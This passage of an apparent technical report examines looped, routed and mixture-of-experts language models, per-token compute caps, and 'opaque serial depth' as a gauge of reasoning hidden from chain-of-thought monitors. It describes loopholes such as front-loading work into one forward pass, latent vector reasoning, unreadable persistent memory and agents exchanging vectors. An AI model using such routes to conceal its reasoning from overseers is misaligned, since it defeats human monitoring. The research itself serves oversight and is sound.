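Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, trained looped models in which a router determines how often each token passes through the shared layers. As in Huginn, the first and last layers run only once. In the version that worked best, with up to three passes, the model takes these steps between them:

1. A small router multiplies each token's vector by learned weights and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.
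2. The tokens with the highest scores go through the shared layers. The others keep their current vectors and skip to the last layer.
3. Before the next pass, another router scores the remaining tokens, and a smaller share of them continues.

All tokens take the first pass, two-thirds take the second and one-third take the third. A token therefore takes two passes on average and three at most.

During training, the router can compare all the tokens in a text, but when the model generates text, the later tokens don't exist yet. Bae and colleagues solved this with an extra training objective that pushes the scores of selected tokens towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so that the router can decide whether a token continues from that token's score alone. This also makes the share of tokens that continue hard to change after training. An operator who wanted more computation per token would probably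 have to retrain the model, so its average computation per token is easier to regulate than Huginn's.

The models in the table all used the same training budget, 1.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The parameter counts leave out the embedding, and the score is the average of six tests.

| Model | Total parameters | Mean passes | Maximum passes | Training tokens | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 315 million | 1 | 1 | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3 |
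| Looped, fixed | 167 million | 2 | 2 | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6 |
| Looped, with router | 167 million | 1.5 | 2 | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1 |
| Looped, fixed | 118 million | 3 | 3 | 20 billion | 2.847 | 41.5 |
| Looped, with router | 118 million | 2 | 3 | 30 billion | 2.793 | 42.6 |

The models with routers did better partly because they used less computation per token, which let them train on more text. But even with the same 20 billion tokens, the two-pass model with a router had a lower loss than the ordinary model (2.775) and used 25 per cent less training compute. Both models run the same maximum number of layers per token. A cap on maximum computation per token would therefore treat them about the same, while a cap on the average would take the router model's saving into account.

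The number of passes a token gets doesn't closely follow its difficulty. Bae and colleagues say that it reflects how much meaning the token carries. In their example, words such as "Drugs" get three passes, but "and" and line breaks get two, which is more than words of moderate importance usually get. In another version, a router set each token's number of passes at the start, and the average score fell from 42.6 to 40.0. The largest models in the study had the dimensions of a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer, so the method remains untested at commercial scale. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) describes a design that learns during pretraining when to stop processing each token. It used about 10 per cent less computation at comparable quality in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

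### LongCat-Flash: experts that do nothing

LongCat-Flash varies its computation without a loop. It is an MoE with 560 billion total parameters and 28 layers. Each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. The router selects 12 of the 768 for each token, so the amount of arithmetic depends on how many of the 12 are ordinary. Active parameters range from 18.6 to 31.3 billion, with a mean of about 27 billion. At two operations per weight, that is 37 to 63 billion FLOP per token, with a mean of 54 billion.

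An ordinary expert has about 38 million weights if it consists of the usual three matrices, so using one in every layer adds 1.06 billion weights, and using 12 in every layer adds 12.7 billion. That equals the difference between the two ends of the range, so the lower figure describes a token that gets no ordinary experts, and the upper figure describes one that gets 12 in every layer. An inspector can calculate the maximum before training, but the mean depends on what the router learns.

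Without intervention, the router uses the zero-computation experts too little. Meituan therefore set a target of an average of eight ordinary experts per token, so each ordinary expert should receive one token in 64. During training, a controller enforces this target with the same kind of selection bias that other MoE developers use to balance the load. After about 20 billion tokens, the mean number of ordinary experts per token stayed within 1 per cent of the target. The standard deviation rose to about three experts, so the number still varied widely between tokens.

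Meituan tested the idea on two smaller models with the same average computation per token. The fixed model always used eight ordinary experts and 6 billion active parameters. The variable model selected 12 experts for each token, of which an average of eight were ordinary, and used 4.2 to 7.0 billion active parameters. It had the lower loss throughout the comparison. A cap of 13 billion FLOP on the maximum computation per token would allow the fixed model and exclude the variable one, although no cap on average computation could distinguish between them.

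A cap on average computation per token would also have to specify the text used to measure it. LongCat-Flash uses more ordinary experts on English than on Chinese or mathematics, so a developer could report a lower average by testing on mathematics. In the first layer, it also spends less computation on function words, numbers and punctuation, but neither pattern is a measure of difficulty.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups zero-computation experts with two other methods. One varies the number of selected experts directly, and the other selects every expert whose score exceeds a threshold. A threshold alone doesn't limit the number of experts selected, so the maximum per token could be far above the mean.

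### Ouro's exit gate and the code that ignores it

After each pass, the gate that lets Ouro leave its loop early estimates the probability that the token should stop there, provided it hasn't stopped already. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the first three passes. The probability of stopping at each pass is then:

- Pass 1: 0.1
- Pass 2: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- Pass 3: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27
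- Pass 4: the remaining 0.27

The program adds these up and takes its output from the first pass at which the total reaches a chosen threshold. The running totals are 0.10, 0.46, 0.73 and 1, so a threshold of 0.3 selects the second pass and a threshold of 0.5 selects the third.

According to *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. They first trained it together with the model, encouraging it to spread its probabilities over all the passes. They then froze the model and trained the gate alone, based on how much each further pass improved the prediction.

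However, the code released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face runs all four passes for every token before the gate selects which output to use, according to Raschka, who writes about model architectures. The gate therefore saves no computation, and Ouro still uses about 21 billion FLOP per token, whatever average exit depth its operator reports.

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to attention. On its fourth pass, a token draws on data that earlier tokens stored during their own fourth pass. If an earlier token stopped after two passes, that data doesn't exist. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens use the data from the last pass that the earlier token completed, rather than avoiding the gap by running every pass for every token. This worked on the released Ouro models without retraining. The table gives results for the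 2.6-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning, averaged over six tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Method | Average passes per written token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes for every token | 2.00 | 48.9 |
| Early exit, threshold 0.3 | 2.24 | 58.4 |
| Early exit, threshold 0.5 | 2.83 | 62.3 |
| Three passes for every token | 3.00 | 61.8 |
| Four passes for every token | 4.00 | 62.1 |

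Early exit matched the full model with about 30 per cent less computation on the tokens it generated, though it still processed the prompt at full depth. But using three passes for every token did almost as well. The gate was much more useful near two passes per token, where a small amount of extra computation raised the score by 9.5 points.

Ouro also varies the number of passes per token less than one would expect. Nearly all tokens stop after the second or third pass, almost none stop after the first, and most stop at the same pass as the token before. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the first stage of training, which encouraged the model to spread out each token's exit probabilities. Their remedy is to encourage this spread only in the average over many tokens, so that individual tokens can differ.

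### Which average counts

Even a correctly measured average can understate the computation. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models with gates like Ouro's and up to eight passes. They distinguish the number of passes the gate predicts, the number a token actually runs, and the number a batch of tokens runs when it has to wait for its slowest member. These are their figures for two models with 370 million parameters and batches of 32 texts:

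| Training method | Predicted | Run by the average token | Run by the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a blend of all passes | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Score each pass separately | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The first model's gate gave the early passes substantial probability, so its predicted number of passes was below four. But the program stopped processing a token only when the cumulative probability reached 90 per cent, usually near the last pass. A developer who reported the prediction would understate the computation by half.

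Batching can remove most of the saving in the worked example too. If 32 texts each produce a token at the same time, each token still has a 10 per cent chance of needing eight passes. The chance that at least one token needs eight is 1 − 0.9³², or 97 per cent. A batch that waits for its slowest token therefore averages 7.8 passes, compared with 1.7 for a single token. Wu and colleagues found that batching also removes most of Ouro's saving.

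Better software can reduce this waste. Because the weights are the same on every pass, a chip can process one token's first pass alongside another's third and start a new token whenever one finishes. Bae and colleagues used this method to generate text up to twice as fast as an ordinary model, with some loss of quality. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a similar scheduler. On GSM8K, both Ouro and Huginn were more accurate with early exit than with a fixed number of passes at the same mean depth. The same model file can therefore stay under a cap on average computation per token when run with one provider's software and exceed it with another's.

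### Late tokens cost more than early ones

Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so computation per token varies even in a model with no router or gate. LongCat-Flash has 28 layers, each with two attention steps, and each step has 64 heads of dimension 128. By the standard formula, attention for each new token takes about 1.8 million FLOP per token already in the window.

| Tokens already in the window | FLOP for weights | FLOP for attention | Total |
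|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37–63 billion | 2 billion | 39–64 billion |
| 30,000 | 37–63 billion | 55 billion | 92–118 billion |
| 128,000 | 37–63 billion | 235 billion | 272–298 billion |

A token's position in the text therefore affects its computation far more than the choice of experts does. A cap of 100 billion FLOP on any single token would in effect limit context length, since LongCat-Flash could exceed it well before its context window was full. Regulators could avoid this by leaving attention out of the count, but a developer could then shift computation into attention. Specifying a context length in the cap avoids both problems.

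### Redwood's limit on the most expensive token

In an appendix to their work on opaque serial depth, researchers at Redwood Research suggest a rule under which no generated token could use more than a fixed multiple of the average FLOP per token, not counting the FLOP used to read the prompt. They don't propose a value for the multiple, and the rule isn't part of their main definition.

They suggest it to close a loophole in an alternative definition, which would count a model's reasoning as readable wherever the model outputs only a small amount of information at a time. A developer could meet that definition in form only. One huge forward pass could work out and store thousands of tokens, and the next several thousand passes could output them one by one with almost no further computation. The model would appear to write one token at a time, but it would have finished the work before anyone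 could read the first token.

If such a model writes 2,000 tokens and does all the work on the first, that token takes 2,000 times the average computation, so a limit of 10 times the average would rule the model out. The looped model with a mean of 1.7 passes and a maximum of 8 has a ratio of 4.7 and would comply. LongCat-Flash has a ratio of about 1.2, not counting attention. Attention alone can't push the ratio above two within an answer that starts from an empty window, because the computation it takes grows linearly with the number of tokens in the window. The ratio could be higher if the average covered all of a provider's traffic, which might be mostly short conversations.

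The prompt has to be exempt because a model processes all of it before writing anything. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 100, counting the prompt's computation toward the first written token would give even an ordinary dense model a ratio of about 99.

The rule doesn't limit the amount of computation. A model that runs eight passes on every token has a ratio of one, while a model that saves computation on easy tokens has a higher ratio and could break the rule. Regulators who want to restrict unseen reasoning would therefore also need an absolute maximum. For opaque serial depth, Redwood Research considers the maximum used in practice most important, though it would also want to know the rough distribution.

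The researchers expect that some legitimate uses would break the rule. They give the example of a general-purpose model controlling robots in real time, which might need forward passes of extremely different lengths and might need to produce a lot of output with little computation. They would handle such applications case by case.

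## Serial depth: how much a model can work out before it writes a token

An ordinary transformer can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) used this limit to argue for overseeing AI models by reading their reasoning, because a model has to think out loud on hard enough tasks.

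### Why long reasoning passes through text

At each layer, the model can update a token's vector using what it computed for earlier tokens at the same layer. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never from a late layer back to an early one. In a model with 48 layers, a result from the last layer can go through the layers again only if the model turns it into a token, which then enters the next forward pass at the first layer. Any chain of computation that doesn't pass through a written token therefore goes through at most 48 layers, however long the text is.

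Neither parameter count nor FLOP measures the length of this chain. Multiplying a vector of 2,048 numbers by a square matrix of weights takes about 8.4 million operations, but with enough hardware, all the multiplications can happen at once. The products can then be added in pairs, the resulting sums added in pairs, and so on. Adding 2,048 products this way takes 11 rounds, so the whole calculation needs only 12 sequential steps. Doubling the width to 4,096 quadruples the number of weights and operations but adds only one step.

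Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in March 2026. They decided against simply counting layers, because designers don't agree on what a layer is. A normalisation step, for instance, could be a layer of its own or part of another one. They used circuit depth instead, a concept from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations, called gates, that each take at most two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The depth of a network f is then the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

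Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

The circuit's size must also be polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this condition, a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit.

To measure opaque serial depth, an analyst marks the points that people can read and applies this count to the path between them. For a model that reasons in ordinary text, the result is the depth of one forward pass. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest possible circuit for a large network, so researchers describe one circuit that performs the computation and count its steps. All the published figures are therefore upper bounds.

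Some theory supports treating depth as a limit on reasoning. If certain widely held conjectures are true, very shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time, such as planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so an inspector can't use them to determine how hard a plan a model with a depth of 5,000 could work out.

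### A small network and the Gemma 3 family

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and sets the result to zero if it is negative (one step). That makes 2.
2. In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps) and again removes negative values (one step). That makes 4.
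3. The output multiplies four values by weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps). That makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Changing the shape of the network shows how loosely depth follows size:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of four neurons | 24 | 9 |
| Two layers of eight neurons | 80 | 11 |
| Three layers of four neurons | 40 | 13 |

The network with three layers has half as many weights as the wide one but is deeper.

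Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the serial depth of the Gemma 3 models both by hand and with a program that reads a model's code. The figures are for the longest text each model accepts, which is about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Width | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
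| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the serial depth. Most of the extra depth comes from its additional layers. The program's figures are about 28 per cent too high because it misses shortcuts that a person would notice. For example, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in a sum that the network is already computing.

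Serial depth hardly increases with longer texts. The hand count for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the window. Going from 512 tokens to 32,768 adds 48 steps, or about 1 per cent. For ordinary transformers, a cap on depth could therefore leave the context length unspecified with little effect, unlike a cap on FLOP per token.

### How depth grows in other designs

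The number of tokens matters far more once a model passes information along outside the text. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' growth formulas, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and R the number of reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out. The last column is for a model with 50 layers and 10,000 tokens or hidden steps, and counts only passes through layers or from one token to the next.

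| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 50 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 10,050 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L × R × (log T + log D) | 500,000 |

A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next within the same layer, so a chain of computation can move forward through 10,000 tokens as well as up through 50 layers. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first instead of choosing a word, and each of these hidden steps adds the depth of a full forward pass. Meta's Coconut is the usual example. In general, carrying state from token to token can increase a model's opaque serial depth without increasing its FLOP per token.

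The formula for recurrent networks gives a worst case, because some designs that look recurrent have a shallow equivalent. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally updates a hidden state token by token, but a program can compute the same result for all tokens in parallel, with an overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Because depth depends on the function a model computes, not on how a company runs it, Redwood Research regards Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

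Memory that lasts between conversations can remove the limit. If a model stores vectors that people can't read, works on them later and stores the result, the chain of unreadable computation can grow for as long as the model is in use. Plain-text notes don't remove the limit, because people can read them at every stage.

### Why Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 or 1,954

In September 2026, Redwood Research published its own version of the measure. By its count, the depth of Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that DeepMind's researchers calculated by hand. Both figures are for the same context length. They differ because Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, while DeepMind's carry out a single operation such as an addition. Redwood also replaces the polynomial size limit with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates.

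These rules reduce the number of steps in several ways. Gemma's numbers are 16 bits long, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and the first round of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. A gate can also multiply two numbers by their weights, add them and remove a negative result in a single step. The biggest reduction comes from normalisation, which Gemma 3 applies to the main vector four times per layer. DeepMind counts 17 steps each time, or 68 of the 169 steps in a typical layer. Redwood runs much of this work in parallel with the matrix multiplications, so it doesn't lengthen the longest path.

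By Redwood's count, a layer that attends only to nearby text takes 73 steps, and one that attends to the whole text takes 79. Gemma 3 1B has 22 layers of the first type and 4 of the other, and choosing the next token takes another 32 steps:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

A legal limit of 3,000 would therefore allow this small model under one method but not the other. Redwood suggests that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method and the same effort at optimisation for both. This would remove most of the difference between methods.

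For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation in which d is the width and S the number of tokens, with logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

It is a useful test of how well parameter count and FLOP serve as proxies for serial depth. The table applies it to four hypothetical dense models at a context length of 131,072 tokens.

| Layers | Width | Layer weights, relative to the first model | Depth |
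|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,192 | 1 | 5,160 |
| 60 | 16,384 | 4 | 5,400 |
| 120 | 8,192 | 2 | 10,320 |
| 240 | 4,096 | 1 | 19,680 |

Quadrupling the weights by making the model wider adds less than 5 per cent to its depth. The last model has as many layer weights as the first and needs about the same FLOP per token on short texts, but it is almost four times as deep. Neither a parameter cap nor a per-token compute cap would distinguish between the two. Developers still have a reason to avoid very deep, narrow models, even though the caps don't discourage them. Such models are slow, because each layer can't start until the one before has finished.

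### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their program on the illustrative MoE with 91 billion total and 11.4 billion active parameters. The model's serial depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. They concluded that MoE models are likely to be shallower than dense ones.

The two models differ in more than their experts, however. The MoE has 28 layers and is 2,048 wide, while Gemma has 48 layers and is 3,840 wide. The researchers measured the MoE on 512 tokens and Gemma on 128,000. The smallest Gemma shows how much these differences matter. It is dense, with 26 layers and about a ninetieth of the MoE's parameters, and the same program gives it a depth of 5,728. If experts were what made a model shallow, a dense model with fewer and narrower layers should not be deeper than the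 MoE.

Much of what remains probably comes from Gemma's normalisation. A plain transformer usually lacks two of the four rescalings in each Gemma layer, as well as the extra one inside the attention step. These account for 48 of the 169 steps in a typical layer of Gemma 3 1B, so a layer without them would take 121 steps, counted by hand. With the program's usual overestimate of 28 per cent, 28 such layers would come to about 4,300 steps. This rough figure is close enough to 4,096 to suggest that a plain dense model of the same shape would have scored about the same as the MoE.

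The design would also lead us to expect this, because combining the outputs of eight parallel experts takes only three rounds of addition. An MoE is shallow if its developer gives it few layers. Developers may well do that when they can add capacity through experts instead, but the design doesn't require it.

A closer comparison gives the opposite result. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the same program on two Gemma 4 models at a context length of 256,000 tokens. The MoE, with 26 billion total and about 4 billion active parameters, had a depth of 21,235, while the dense model, with 31 billion parameters, had a depth of 13,750. The program works from the code as written, so part of this gap could come from how the code sends tokens to experts rather than from the design itself. Even so, the figures show that an MoE does not always have low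 depth, and that a model with far fewer active parameters can have a higher depth.

Redwood's approximation allows a fairer comparison of the three models with nearly equal FLOP per token. At 16,384 tokens, it gives a serial depth of about 2,100 for DeepMind's MoE, 3,800 for Gemma 3 12B and 14,400 for the looped Ouro 2.6B. These are estimates, since the formula assumes standard proportions and attention to the whole text in every layer. But the models rank in the opposite order by total parameters, so a parameter cap that allows only Ouro would allow the model with the greatest serial depth of the three.

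### Depth and active parameters

In the models that companies build, depth rises slowly with size. Redwood Research compared open-weight models and found that depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so a model with ten times as many active parameters is about 1.8 times as deep. The Gemma 3 family is close to this trend, which predicts a 2.4-fold increase in depth for a 27-fold increase in size. The hand counts show a 2.6-fold increase.

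On this trend, a regulator who wanted to halve the depth of new models through a per-token compute cap would have to cut active parameters about 14-fold. That would make the models much worse at everything, including tasks nobody wants to restrict. The trend also only reflects what developers have chosen so far. Loops don't follow it, and a developer under a tight compute cap would have more reason to use them or to build narrower models.

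Redwood combines its exponent with the Chinchilla result that the best number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute. Depth should then grow roughly as the one-eighth power of training compute. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and the group would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

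Sheffield and colleagues consider depth worth tracking mainly because it grows so slowly. Developers have made models reason for longer mainly by having them write more, which leaves opaque depth unchanged, so a sudden rise would point to a change of design. Running every layer twice would add as much depth as several years of ordinary growth, and a thousand steps of continuous latent reasoning would multiply depth by a thousand.

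### Steps that do no reasoning

A count of steps can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, is unusually deep for its design. Redwood Research traces this to two procedures in each of the model's 61 layers that repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers. Each procedure takes about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But with so few numbers and no learned weights, a procedure like this can't do any planning. Without these procedures, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter.

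Redwood acknowledges this flaw in its definition. A company could easily justify an exception here by disclosing how few operations and learned weights the procedure uses. Larger gates would also help, since a single gate with 256 input bits could perform a whole run of the procedure. A better remedy might be to weight each path by the amount of computation along it, but nobody has worked out such a measure. It would combine depth with FLOP, which suggests that neither is enough alone.

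Kimi-K3, from another Chinese company, is harder to classify. It replaces some ordinary attention with a method that keeps a running summary of the text and corrects it with each new token. As with Mamba, a program can compute the result in parallel, but with somewhat more overhead. The additional steps involve learned weights and the content of the text, so Redwood doesn't dismiss them. Redwood considers Kimi-K3 somewhat more worrying than a normal transformer of its size, but probably less worrying than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

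These errors are small compared with the differences the measure is meant to detect. An overestimate of a third makes little difference when judging whether a model can reason through a thousand hidden steps, but it would be a serious problem for a legal threshold set just above the depth of current models.

### What counts as readable

The choice of readable points affects the result more than any detail of the gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide which points are readable. An inspector can test whether people, or another AI model acting for them, can answer questions about the computation from the text alone. Or the inspector can look at how the model was trained, because text is more likely to mean what it appears to mean if the model learned to imitate human writing and had few incentives to use words differently. They acknowledge that both approaches require judgement.

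Redwood's rule depends only on how a model is trained, so a company can apply it before spending money on a model. The model must have learned its tokens from material that people understand, including computer code and images. The developer must not add new symbols without human meanings, or change the model so that it treats its words as some other type of data. Training also must not adjust the tokens directly to make them more useful to later steps, as it does with the vectors inside a network. The rule allows ordinary reinforcement learning.

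The two groups disagree about some designs. One method feeds the model a blend of several likely words at each reasoning step instead of a single word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call the blend readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Redwood would not, because such blends weren't in the training data and ordinary language has nothing like them. For a chain of 1,000 steps, their figures for serial depth would differ by a factor of 1,000.

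DiffusionGemma, a Google model that anyone can download, shows the same problem. It starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the draft text and a vector for every position to the next. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable, a 26-fold difference. The first figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so that figure would be about a third as high in normal use.

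They then tested whether the vectors carry information that words could not. When they restricted each vector to the eight most likely tokens for its position, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent also worked. Most of these tokens were the word that finally appeared, a similar word or one from nearby in the text. Many of the top eight tokens had no clear meaning, apparently because the model already gave its first choice a high probability and the others were arbitrary.

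This is good evidence for treating DiffusionGemma as readable, and in separate tests its output was about as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's. But Engels and colleagues don't consider their argument conclusive, and they warn that heavier reinforcement learning or larger drafts could change that conclusion. Redwood still classifies the model as deep, because its vectors were not trained to correspond to text that people understand. Redwood also doubts that methods for inspecting internal states will keep working as well on larger models.

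For ordinary models, Redwood's rule is instead too lenient, because it counts garbled reasoning as readable. Redwood considered requiring the text to stay legible, but this would encourage companies to train the reasoning to look like good English, which could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Companies also couldn't know in advance whether their models would meet the requirement.

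### Depth and what models can do without writing

Depth is a proxy for how much a model can reason without writing anything down. Researchers can also test this ability directly by asking for an answer with no written reasoning. In an earlier study, Redwood Research tested Claude Opus 4.5 this way on mathematics problems and found that it solved half of those that take a person about 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months, though this trend covers only Anthropic's leading models.

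Nine months is much shorter than the three to four years in which Redwood expects depth to double. The comparison is loose because the two trends come from different sets of models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models have learned to do more with each step, perhaps through better training or by working on more parts of a problem in parallel. Several models in the same study also did substantially better when the prompt repeated the problem, which gives a model more tokens to compute on but hardly any more depth. A limit on depth would thus slow the growth of unseen reasoning without stopping it.

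*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also measured time horizons without written reasoning. Among the open-weight models tested, time horizons doubled with about every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If the layers were the cause, even a modest increase in depth would matter a great deal. The researchers have little confidence in the exact number, however, because their experiments with open models had several confounding factors. Models with more layers also usually have more parameters and more training, so the association doesn't show what depth would do with everything else held fixed. The experiments on looped models come closer to isolating the effect of depth, since extra passes add steps without adding weights.

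Direct tests of unseen reasoning may understate a model's ability, because the model may not perform at its best when it has to answer at once. Training it to do so may create an ability that it didn't have before. Redwood Research therefore recommends using these tests alongside depth, not in place of it. A developer can calculate depth before training but can measure unseen reasoning ability only afterwards.

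Even an accurate measure of unseen reasoning would not be enough to determine how dangerous a model is. Redwood is concerned with harmful plans that take many steps to develop, and it accepts that a model could do some harm with very little hidden reasoning. Even when the text is readable, a reader may not understand how the model got from one statement to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a text diffusion model that changes its draft from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" without showing the reason for the change.

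Depth also doesn't measure how many models are working together. A group of AI agents that exchanged unreadable vectors could do far more hidden computation than one agent, even if no single chain of steps were longer. Redwood proposes tracking the total FLOP of any group of models that communicate without readable text. This is one of the few cases where counting operations measures hidden computation better than depth does, but the count is for the whole group rather than per token.

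GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to connect depth with oversight when a model's design is secret. OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability, the extent to which its reasoning reveals what it is doing, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reasons are not publicly established, but Redwood considers greater depth a plausible contributor. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. Training can also make reasoning less informative without changing depth, so knowing Astra's depth would not be enough to identify the cause.

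## Reverse-engineering looped and sparse models

When a model's written reasoning leaves out part of its computation, inspectors can look for that part inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the algorithm a trained network uses, much as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Researchers switch off parts of the network, alter the vectors between layers or translate those vectors into words. A small model seems easier to study this way than a large one, but how much easier depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

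### Explaining every weight or following one answer

To explain a model fully, a researcher has to explain every distinct weight, because any weight left out might matter on an untried input. This work grows with the total parameter count. Explaining how the model got from one prompt to one answer only involves the weights used on that prompt. But a weight used in four passes has to be traced four times, and each step depends on the ones before it.

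| Model | Distinct weights | Weight uses per token | Block applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | about 10 billion | 192 |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 3.5 billion | about 50 billion | 132 |
| Gemma 3 12B (text) | 11.8 billion | 11.8 billion | 48 |
| DeepMind's illustrative MoE | 91.3 billion | 11.4 billion | 28 |

A parameter cap limits the first column and a per-token compute cap limits the second. Neither limits the third.

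Most research so far has followed single behaviours. It looks for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour such as closing a bracket. A collection of circuits doesn't add up to a full account, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. They tried to explain weights one at a time instead:

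1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most.
2. A language model wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark".
3. They restored the weight only where a rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most a quarter.
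4. They repeated the test on ten pieces of new text.

One of the models tested was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with about 70 million parameters. For 12 per cent of its sampled weights, a rule passed on the text used to write it, but only 0.4 per cent had a rule that passed reliably on new text. Few language models in use today would fit under a cap of 70 million parameters, yet by this test even a model that small remains almost entirely unexplained.

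The test may understate how much of a dense model can be understood. Dense models seem to spread each concept over many weights and use each weight for many concepts, which researchers call superposition. If so, a single weight is the wrong unit to study, and dividing the model into better-chosen parts might make more of it understandable. The test is also limited because even a successful rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

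### Reading a looped model after each pass

The logit lens is a common way to read a vector partway through a network. It applies the matrix that normally turns the final vector into vocabulary scores. In an ordinary transformer the result is an approximation, because the middle layers were not trained to feed that matrix. A looped model ends every pass at the same place in the network, so *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reads each pass with the model's own output stage and treats the result as exact.

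Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this property to track how Huginn answered 260 multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability of each of four options after each of 30 passes. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. The probability was at first spread over all the options, then was highest for "fish", and finally was highest for "echinoderm".

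Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of the backtracking cases, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance level of 25 per cent, but a third would be fairer because their figures divide all the abandoned answers among three wrong options. The search also took 54 per cent more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd.

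They conclude that looped models are "uniquely transparent". Their evidence that backtracking improves the answers is weaker. Accuracy was higher in cases with a reversal, but those cases may have involved different kinds of question. Only 52 per cent of reversals ended at the right answer.

An earlier study of the same model came to a much less optimistic conclusion. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn small sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without writing any steps. They then read the vector after every layer with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first runs the vector through Huginn's exit layers. The results depended heavily on the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "unity", while the coda lens gave digits for the same vector. After the first layer,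 the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer" and "clarification".

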